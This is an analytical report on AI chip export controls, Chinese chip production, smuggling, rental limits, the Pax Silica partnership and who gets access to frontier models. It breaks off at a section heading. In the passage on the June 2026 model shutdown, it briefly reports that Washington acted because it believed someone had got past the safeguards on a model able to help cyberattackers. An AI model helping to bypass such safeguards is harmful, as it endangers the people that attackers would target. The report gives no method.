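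Chip companies applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the US government approved 879,868, according to Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. Far fewer had arrived by July, when a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

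By November, about 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026). Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips that quarter would come to only $4,000 per chip, so either Nvidia had not yet booked most of these sales or the count is too high. Nvidia has since stopped the shipments without explaining why. For most of 2026, then, China's own import limits did at least as much as American law to keep these chips out.

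### What Huawei and its suppliers can make

Without EUV machines, SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, has to use DUV light and expose the same layer several times to print finer lines. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of misalignment. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this twofold advantage until 2030.

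Larger chips could make up for lower transistor density, but they are more likely to contain a defect. In a simple model, the share of working chips is e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Huawei's 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, had two processor dies (pieces of silicon) of about 665 square millimetres each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. At an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of the larger dies would work and 45% of the smaller ones. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies for this reason. But smaller dies reduce processing power, and the Ascend 950 has about half that of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022.

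A widely quoted estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027 comes from McGuire's study. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues for tighter controls, repeats these numbers without mentioning that they come from McGuire's aggressive scenario. That scenario has twice as many chips as the median one. In the median scenario, Huawei's output starts below 3% of Nvidia's and falls to 1% by 2027.

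Epoch AI's newer estimate of Huawei's production is higher than McGuire's median. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same processing power, Huawei would make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output would be just under 4% of Nvidia's. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an estimate of 1% to 2%, which compares Huawei with all US production. The three estimates use different methods, but the gap is at least twenty-fivefold in all of them.

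Even Huawei's small share depends partly on foreign parts. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and most of the rest will use Korean memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Memory should then become less of an obstacle. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in processing power per unit of memory to grow from about threefold to ninefold. Even if China expanded HBM production 18-fold by the end of 2030, Huawei would make only 12% to 18% as much computing power in 2030 as Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

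These comparisons count theoretical processing power. Huawei's chips do better when speed is limited by how fast a chip can read its memory, as it often is when a model generates answers. Huawei also links thousands of weaker chips into one system, but it has not published the figures needed to judge how well the largest systems work. Its software is less mature than Nvidia's, which probably widens the gap in practice. DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025).

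### How much computing power China has

China's share of the world's computing power is larger than its share of chip production because its companies have also bought, smuggled and rented foreign chips.

| What is counted | China's share |
|---|---|
| Huawei's 2026 output, compared with Nvidia's | Just under 4% |
| Leading AI chips owned by Chinese companies at the end of 2025, without smuggled ones | Just over 5% |
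| Computing power that China can use, including smuggled and rented chips | About 12% |

The ownership figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which found that China's share had fallen over time. The last figure comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million). China's laboratories can therefore use a share of the world's computing power more than twice the ownership figure. If China has an eighth of the total, the rest of the world has seven times as much. Anthropic cites a study that puts the American advantage at roughly 11 times, but only if Washington tightens its restrictions.

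Chinese companies say that the shortage hurts them. DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint, including in a technical paper in December 2025. An executive at one of China's large cloud companies said that getting restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. According to Epoch AI, Tang Jie of Z.ai said that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening. Companies may exaggerate a shortage to win government support, but these statements agree with the production estimates, and companies rarely tell their customers and investors that they are falling behind.

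### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. Epoch AI added up the chips alleged in court cases and news reports to have left legal supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000.

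The combined estimate ranges widely, from 290,000 to 1.6 million smuggled chips, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI allowed for a detection rate between 10% and 80%. At 1.6 million, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI computing power.

Two cases account for most of the known volume of suspected smuggling. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a company that sent them on to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inspections found only about 86,000 of them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. This gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it,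 because countries often record the same trade differently.

### Rented chips

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres owned by non-Chinese companies. American rules barred exports to a third country "for an entity" based in China, but did not clearly cover renting out the chips' computing power. The US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, had advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

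The Bureau of Industry and Security reversed its position in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Data centres anywhere now need a licence to provide large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips to companies based in China. The rule can apply to chips installed years ago. Most sales of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for American companies.

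The limit is about 750 H100s. Running at 40% of their peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, that many chips would take about five months to do as many operations as it took to train DeepSeek's R1. Small developers can therefore stay below the limit, but frontier companies can't. Splitting the work between data centres doesn't get around the limit, because it applies to linked data centres as a group.

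The agency now argues that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, which surprised many companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). It may have trouble defending this in court because it earlier supported a bill in Congress to give it power over remote access. Suppliers have already reacted. Nvidia stopped server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and a cloud executive complained that nobody knew how to apply for a licence, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*.

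### Whether the rental limits have delayed Chinese models

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and no delay so far can be confidently attributed to it. Data centres that were already renting to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, so some can keep serving those customers until mid-February 2027.

Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. Tom's Hardware blamed reduced access to chips, but the Reuters report it drew on, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, attributes the delay so far partly to stronger defences against distillation. One person familiar with the matter expected the rule to delay the model further, from the end of the year to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

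Moonshot is more exposed because it prefers to rent computing power abroad. It usually releases a major model every six months, and it expects that interval to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas access. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around the middle of 2027 instead of in January. This delay is an anonymous source's worst-case forecast. Moonshot is already looking for computing power in Europe, which the rule also covers, and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

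DeepSeek will be a useful comparison because it has trained its models inside China. If the rental limits matter most, Moonshot should fall behind DeepSeek during 2027. If defences against distillation matter more, both should slow down.

### What allies chose and what American law imposed

Much of this record reflects the reach of American law more than allies' willingness to cooperate. The United States claims authority over foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, and nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools.

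| Restriction | Whose law | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines (2019) | Dutch | Former ASML staff and used parts |
| Better DUV machines and other tools (2022–23) | American, Japanese and Dutch | Stocking up before the rules took effect |
| TSMC's production for Huawei (2020) | American, applied in Taiwan | Nearly three million dies obtained illicitly |
| Nvidia's advanced chips (2022) | American | Smuggling and rental |
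| High-bandwidth memory (2024) | American, applied in South Korea | A stockpile of more than ten million stacks |

The Dutch ban on EUV sales has worked best, since China is not known to have obtained a complete machine. Allied consent is only part of the reason, because a machine that weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant service from its maker is also much harder to smuggle than a chip. The comparison still shows that allied help matters most in stopping covert sales. American law could stop TSMC from openly serving Huawei, but by McGuire's count TSMC still made nearly three million dies for Huawei's Ascend chips in 2023 and 2024.

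Dutch and Japanese cooperation was only partly voluntary. ASML's machines contain American parts, so the United States could have tried to block their sale on its own. When it extended its rules on foreign-made tools in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not South Korea. Governments therefore had a reason to adopt their own controls before the United States imposed its rules.

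Defence treaties don't predict which countries help the United States with chip controls. Taiwan's factories are indispensable, though it has no defence treaty with the United States, while Thailand, a treaty ally since 1954, is one of five countries named in the rental rule as having a high risk of diversion. Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and tighter chip controls, so the United States now relies on penalties to get help from some of its partners.

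### What CoCom delayed

From 1949 to 1994, the Western allies ran a similar system through CoCom, a committee in Paris that kept lists of goods its members would not sell to communist countries. By the end it had 17 members, including Japan, Australia and most of NATO. It had no founding treaty, and any member could veto a change to the lists or an exception.

The Soviet bloc's lag in computers shows what CoCom could achieve, but it is hard to measure how much of the lag CoCom caused. IBM announced its System/360 computers in 1964, and the Soviet bloc's copies did not appear until the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. CoCom made it harder to buy Western machines and the tools to build them, but the Soviet Union's planned economy was also bad at turning designs into reliable products. The effect of controls on China is hard to measure for a similar reason, since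 Chinese chipmakers would probably trail TSMC for some years even without them.

CoCom members repeatedly put trade first. CoCom's rules for China were stricter than those for the Soviet Union until 1957, when Britain dropped the extra restrictions and others followed. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Their governments told them to honour their contracts, and the administration gave way within months. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for shaping quieter submarine propellers.

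In *Economic Containment* (1992), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno traces some of CoCom's weakness in the 1970s to the United States itself, which sought more and more exceptions for its own exporters. The H200 decision could weaken chip controls in the same way, because a Dutch government that forbids ASML to sell a machine can reasonably ask why Nvidia may sell chips.

Today's controls need fewer participants than CoCom did, because the Dutch company ASML and a handful of others can block a whole step of chipmaking. But they cost each participant more in lost sales. The Soviet bloc was a small market for Western technology, whereas China recently bought two fifths of ASML's machines.

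### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

Critics argue that controls give Chinese chipmakers a large captive market, which subsidies can't provide. Brookings' *Ball game's over* contends that American companies have already lost China's AI chip market, and that extending controls to third countries would mostly isolate American suppliers. After the rental rule, Tencent and Alibaba told investors that Chinese laboratories would have to rely more on domestic chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Huawei has also stationed engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters, and working regularly with a leading laboratory should improve Huawei's software.

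Defenders of the controls reply that China set out to replace foreign chips long before 2022. Its national chip fund dates from 2014 and its Made in China 2025 plan from 2015. Beijing's response to the H200 supports their argument. In December 2025, McGuire thought Beijing was almost certainly refusing the weaker H20 as a ploy to get better chips. The United States then approved the H200, and Beijing restricted that too. China's leaders apparently want domestic chips enough to accept a shortage, even when American ones are available.

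Market share is a poor measure of how well the controls work. Bernstein Research expects Chinese-made chips to rise from 17% of the home market in 2023 to 55% in 2027, according to Forkast, but that share would also rise if China bought fewer foreign chips and had less computing power overall. The controls have probably sped up China's adoption of its own chips more than its ability to make good ones, since SMIC still lacks the machines it needs. If Epoch AI is right that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, the allied advantage in chipmaking will last much longer than any lead in models has. That advantage is most at risk in the early 2030s, when Chinese EUV machines might start to work.

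### China's leverage through rare earths

China can also restrict supplies that other countries need. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths and makes an even larger share of the strong magnets that contain them. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of these metals. Within weeks, carmakers in the United States, Europe and Japan had to pause some production.

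That October, China announced much wider controls, including case-by-case review of rare earths for advanced chips. They also covered some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material, much as American law covers foreign chips made with American tools. About three weeks later, the two governments agreed to a truce. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule extending its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

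China's controls on magnets can stop a car factory within weeks, while American controls on chips slow a country's AI over years. A government under pressure from closed factories will therefore tend to give way first, even if its own controls would do more damage in the long run. China's controls also hurt American allies that had no say in the chip rule, which gives them a reason to oppose the next one.

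Rare earths are easier to replace in principle, because other countries have the ores and the chemistry is well known, but replacing them takes a long time. Japan began looking for other suppliers in 2010, after China interrupted shipments during a dispute over a fishing boat. More than a decade later, it had reduced China's share of its imports from about 90% to about 60%. Until the allies have other sources, China can retaliate against new chip controls by withholding rare earths, and do economic damage within weeks. It has already promised "necessary measures" in response to the rental rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

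## What partners have signed and whose AI they use

About 25 governments, counting the European Union, have signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica, the US-led partnership on AI supply chains. The declaration commits them to almost nothing. Partners most want chips and access to the strongest models, but both depend on separate decisions by the US government, which cut off even its closest allies without warning in June 2026. Customers in allied countries still buy mainly American AI, though many developers there also build on free Chinese models.

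### How Pax Silica grew

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom. Some accounts list more countries because the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) attended the launch without signing. Qatar and the UAE signed soon after, and in February India became the tenth member, according to News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026).

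The EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece signed Pax Silica on 23 June, two days before the second summit in Washington. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August. It also counted 35 signatories to a separate statement on AI opportunity, in which governments agreed to favour light regulation and explore exporting AI systems together. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) treated all 35 as Pax Silica members, though it noted that Bahrain, one of the 35, had not yet been admitted.

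The membership leaves out Canada and Mexico, which Campbell and Doshi included in their proposed coalition. The Atlantic Council listed Taiwan as a partner that had not signed, though its factories make most of the chips the initiative exists to protect.

### What the texts require

In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members "encourage" joint projects, "seek" ways to secure supply chains and "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The text has no deadlines, budget, voting rules or penalties, and does not mention China. Members recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, so each government can still set its own.

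Before the EU joined the US initiative, the European Commission told member states that the declaration was "not legally binding" and would not affect export controls, the screening of foreign investment or the EU's right to make its own rules, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US*. Some governments had worried that the United States might use the initiative to divide them. The Commission also planned to ask Washington to confirm that the EU could buy advanced chips without export restrictions.

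The most useful allied cooperation on chips began years before Pax Silica. The Netherlands looks like the most valuable recruit because ASML is Dutch, but the Dutch government had been keeping ASML's best machines from China since 2019, and nothing in the declaration requires it to do more.

On 15 November 2026, the ten members that had joined by February signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands, which joined later, did not sign, but they may not have had the chance because the occasion was a "Founders Retreat".

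The new declaration, which Tulsa Today printed in full, says members should protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. It defines sensitive technologies as those that would give a hostile actor a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy supplies and data networks. But the signatories attached no list of goods, and they only "resolved to establish" working groups. Three days later, *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the UAE's state news agency WAM, still described the five groups as proposed. The members had discussed what the groups might deliver over the next six months.

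The ten governments did not agree on a name for the technology. The US government now calls it "super intelligence", which some participants take to mean artificial intelligence, according to a footnote.

An alliance can control technology without a binding treaty, as CoCom did with its lists of banned goods and its rulings on exceptions. Pax Silica has neither lists nor a procedure for exceptions, so members have no specific rules to break yet.

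### How much money is behind it

In March 2026 Jacob Helberg, the US official who created Pax Silica, announced a plan to put $250 million into an investment consortium that would also include Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala. Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026) reported that the consortium would bring together up to $1 trillion in assets. That is the total value of what the investors manage, and they have not promised to spend it on supply chains. The American contribution would equal 0.025% of that total. *US Announces $250 Million Funding for Pax Silica Initiative* (Manoj, 2026) reported that Helberg was still working with Congress to get the money.

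Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* found few tangible results after the June summit. The exceptions included a training programme with Stanford University and Pax Pass, a pilot project to speed trusted cargo through Panama. A planned industrial park in the Philippines still needed final agreements with companies. Bean supports Pax Silica and considers it better placed than any similar initiative, which makes this assessment harder to dismiss.

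Bean hoped for investments, congressional funding or contracts to buy minerals by the first anniversary in December 2026. The San Francisco Declaration contains none of these.

### Chips for the Gulf and licences for Singapore

Some partners have received much more through their own deals. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually use five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. That November, the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or the equivalent.

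A year later, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced an agreement to export "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced chips to Qatar (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Even $20 billion would be 80 times the planned US contribution to the Pax Silica consortium, though the value of the chips delivered may not match the announced figure.

Countries do not seem to get chips by signing Pax Silica, since the approval for G42 came a month before Pax Silica existed. The Gulf states instead offer energy and capital and accept close supervision. In February 2026 G42 proposed a system that would continuously show where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised.

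These purchases probably bind partners more tightly than a declaration does. A country that has built its data centres around Nvidia's chips and software would need years and a lot of money to change supplier. But two of the customers, the UAE and Qatar, have no mutual defence treaties with the United States, and nothing obliges them to side with it in a dispute with China.

Signing gives a member little protection from export controls, as Singapore found. It helped found Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day, the Commerce Department announced licence requirements for advanced chips going to five more countries, including Singapore (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

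The Biden administration's tiered limits put India, Singapore and the UAE in the middle group, below the closest allies. Pax Silica was supposed to end this kind of treatment. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called it a complete reversal for India, because it promised access and set no licence requirement. The November 2026 rule formally scrapped the Biden tiers, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a Chinese report on the American changes. But the same rule brought back licence requirements for Singapore.

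### The American export programme

The Commerce Department also runs a programme to help American companies sell complete AI systems abroad, from chips to finished applications. The International Trade Administration announced in July that groups of companies had sent in 78 applications. In November the department chose 33 groups, led by 19 companies including Microsoft, IBM and Palo Alto Networks.

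Officials will market these packages to foreign buyers. The groups can also get faster export licences and help with federal finance. Selection does not give them contracts, as The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected For US AI Exports Programme* points out, so the 33 selections show what American companies want to sell and are not evidence of what partners have bought.

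The Atlantic Council considered it a weakness that foreign companies appeared to be ineligible to join the programme's groups. A partner government could buy an American system, but its own industry would get little of the work. The White House had announced a separate initiative to include partners' companies, but the Commerce Department's March guidance did not mention it.

### Who gets the strongest models

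Anthropic's most powerful models in 2026 were unusually good at finding software flaws, so defenders around the world wanted them early. Access changed repeatedly during the year.

| Date in 2026 | Access outside the United States |
|---|---|
| April | Britain's AI Security Institute tests Mythos Preview, while EU agencies have almost no contact with it |
| Early June | Anthropic announces access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries |
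| 12 June | The US government bars all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns for more than 100 approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| September | The EU's cybersecurity agency gets Mythos 5, but nobody outside the United States has Mythos 5.1 |
| October | Britain's institute is testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon |

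Britain's early access to Mythos gave it some advantage. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that POLITICO asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about the model in April, and only Germany's confirmed that it was even in talks with Anthropic. The June expansion of access also favoured allies. Bug.hr's *Anthropic proširuje pristup modelu Mythos, dolazi i u Europu* cites a Financial Times list that included NATO, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and ten other countries. Of the countries named, only Switzerland and India are neither US treaty allies nor members of the Five Eyes intelligence group.

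The US order of 12 June made no exception for any of these partners. It even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access, while the American companies Dragos and Cisco kept an earlier preview version.

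The government relented two weeks later, starting with American organisations. Foreign staff at those on the approved list could use Mythos 5 without an export licence, but organisations not on the list still needed one, according to ARY News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). ENISA got access only in September, and not to the newest version (Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026)).

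Washington issued the order because it believed that someone had found a way past the safeguards on a model that could help attackers. Most customers had Fable back within three weeks. A State Department representative told The National that protecting critical technologies was compatible with American dominance and that Pax Silica rested on that understanding. At the June summit, American officials assured India that they would not cut off its access to AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*.

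Britain's experience that autumn makes such assurances hard to rely on. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, later announced that the institute was testing the latest models. But he added that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Britain is a treaty ally, an intelligence partner and a founding member of Pax Silica, so no other country is likely to have a stronger claim to access.

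The shutdown quickly became a selling point for alternatives. In India, Anthropic's second-largest market, it prompted calls for a $5 billion national AI fund and wider use of open models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument yet*. Tokyo-based Sakana AI launched a system that switches between several publicly available models and advertised it as free from export-control risk. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that the system still runs on American labs' models, so it protects customers against losing one supplier but not against a general American ban.

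During the two weeks Fable was switched off, the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the best available model on Arena's ranking for web development.

### What China offers

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. A Chinese vice foreign minister presented the plan to representatives of more than 30 countries, including South Korea, Qatar and Germany. All three later signed the American declaration. Xi Jinping promoted the organisation again at a summit of Pacific economies that autumn. China presents the organisation as a way to share AI with poorer countries and to stop a few countries and companies from monopolising the technology.

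In 2024 more than 140 countries co-sponsored China's United Nations resolution on helping poorer countries build AI skills and infrastructure, over five times as many as have signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Neither document is binding, and a government can support both Chinese and American initiatives without giving anything up, so the number of supporters isn't a good guide to whose AI a country will use.

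China's open-weight models matter more in practice because users don't have to join anything and Beijing can't cut them off. This addresses the main fear raised by the June shutdown. But users still depend on Chinese companies for new versions, and may need foreign chips to run the models.

### Which models people use

The measures of use give different answers because each covers a different group of users.

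Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, found that Chinese developers had 17% of downloads in the year to August 2025 and American developers had just under 16%. The figures exclude nearly all the leading American models, which aren't available to download. A download for a student's experiment also counts the same as one for a bank's customer-service system, and automated software can download one model thousands of times.

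The Chinese share is smaller when measured by developers' paid and free requests. OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, studied 100 trillion tokens of text that passed through it. Chinese open-weight models handled about 13% of those tokens on average over the year to November 2025, though they came close to 30% in some weeks. OpenRouter's customers like to compare models, so they are probably more willing than most to try a Chinese one. The figures also exclude large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and anyone who runs a model on their own machines.

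Chatbot use divides more clearly along political lines. In January 2026 Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, but very little in North America and most of Europe. Its share was also higher in Africa than in most other regions, partly because it is free and doesn't require a credit card. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and based these estimates on its own data, but the pattern is plausible because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in several of these countries.

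Claude is popular in several Pax Silica countries. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Israelis used it about seven times as much as their share of the world's working-age population would predict, and Singaporeans more than four times as much. The figures cover only one company's product, but they show demand that did not depend on any declaration.

Several allied governments have restricted DeepSeek. Italy's data protection authority blocked its app in January 2025. Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices, South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months, and the Czech government later barred its products from public administration. These measures respond mainly to the risk that personal or official data will reach servers in China. They generally don't stop a company from running DeepSeek's published weights on its own computers.

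Much Chinese AI enters allied countries as the base for local models. The Emirati developers of K2 Think built it on Alibaba's Qwen. In November 2025, Singapore's national AI programme also used Qwen for a version of its Southeast Asian language model, after building earlier versions on American models. Usage statistics count people who use either model as users of local AI, so they probably understate how much partners rely on Chinese work.

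R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* argued in 2025 that American controls had driven allies away and that many countries were turning towards Beijing. It gave no usage figures, and the figures above support only part of its argument. Developers in partner countries do adopt Chinese models when they are cheap and good enough. According to Axios, GLM-5.2 cost about a fifth as much to run as GPT-5.5 and scored similarly on the Artificial Analysis index. But there is little sign that allied customers have abandoned American services, and a developer can easily use both.

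### Whom allied publics trust

Opinion of the United States has fallen much faster than use of its technology. In ten high-income countries that the Pew Research Center surveys regularly, the median share of people with a favourable view of the United States fell from 51% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. For China, it rose from 23% to 32%, narrowing the gap between the two from 28 percentage points to three.

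The United States still had a clearer lead over China in trust to regulate AI. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 27% for China and 53% for the EU.

Surveys published in 2026 were worse for the United States. The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, found that 16% of EU citizens considered the United States an ally, while 20% saw it as a rival or an enemy. In a Politico poll that February, 57% of Canadians thought it better to depend on China than on the United States under President Trump, and 23% thought the opposite. The Politico question named Trump, who will leave office in 2029, so the answers may reflect dislike of him more than a lasting change of loyalty. The polls also didn't ask respondents to give anything up, and few respondents choose the software their employer uses.

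### Europe's plans for independence

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission published a package on technological sovereignty, according to SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026). The package included a second Chips Act to strengthen Europe's own supply of semiconductors. Member states' representatives were due to approve joining Pax Silica the same day.

The European Commission argued in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that working with other countries would help Europe become more independent. But France described the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. Helberg's own position gives the critics some support. According to XYZ.pl's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*, he presents Pax Silica as an alternative to "digital sovereignty" projects, which he thinks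 can lead countries to pay for inefficient copies of what already exists.

Other critics agree with the French. *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, an opinion article from the French outlet Mediapart published in Spanish by infoLibre, calls the EU's position advanced vassalage. Ding Chun of Fudan University in Shanghai told China's state-run Global Times that Europe could face American legal restrictions on chips and pressure to buy American products (Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*). The declaration imposes neither, but the United States can impose both without it, as its rules on foreign-made chips and its June order on models have shown.

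Europe is still far from independent of American technology. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of the European cloud market, and European companies had about 15%, according to Synergy Research Group. The EU wants to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large data centres, but those centres will still need chips designed by Nvidia or another American company. In September 2025 ASML, Europe's strongest chip company, invested €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral, Europe's best-known AI laboratory. Mistral's models have since remained behind the leading Chinese ones.

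Europe could also bargain harder with what it already has. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that the lack of a common semiconductor policy weakens Europe's position, even though it controls the lithography bottleneck through ASML. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) recommends small coalitions in which each member contributes something the others lack. In the supply chain for optical chip components, for example, a French company makes the base material, an Israeli one processes the wafers, and American and Swedish companies specialise in lasers.

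Liu also cites a 2019 dispute as a warning. Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing its own suppliers. Both countries are US treaty allies and later helped found Pax Silica, so even close partners have treated dependence on each other as a risk to reduce.

### Partnerships between companies

Companies have kept their AI alliances by making them less exclusive. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its only cloud provider. Under a new agreement in October 2025, Microsoft took a stake of about 27% and kept rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032. OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, but Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's other computing contracts. Within a week, OpenAI had signed a $38 billion deal with Amazon. In April 2026, another revision made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive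 and let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud company.

Microsoft looked for other partners too. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Anthropic already had Amazon and Google as investors and suppliers. The partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI has lasted, but it no longer keeps rivals out. Amazon needed only a large contract to become an OpenAI supplier alongside Microsoft, and Microsoft joined Anthropic's suppliers the same way.

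## How analysts rank model leads, computing power, adoption and allies

Anthropic ranks a lead in models first. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, ranks adoption first, and advocates of allied coalitions rank allies first. Much of this disagreement is about timing. Analysts who expect the next few years to be decisive care most about models, and those who expect a contest lasting decades care more about adoption and industry. No published exercise or survey seems to have compared the value of a longer model lead with that of stronger alliances.

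Expert judgement is weak evidence about which advantage will matter most, because no such contest has played out yet. It is more useful for finding the assumptions behind a policy and what would prove them wrong. Experts can also misjudge the present. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told a US Senate committee that China trailed in language models by "years, not months". Eight months later, a Chinese model scored higher than the 14-month-old GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index.

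### Models first

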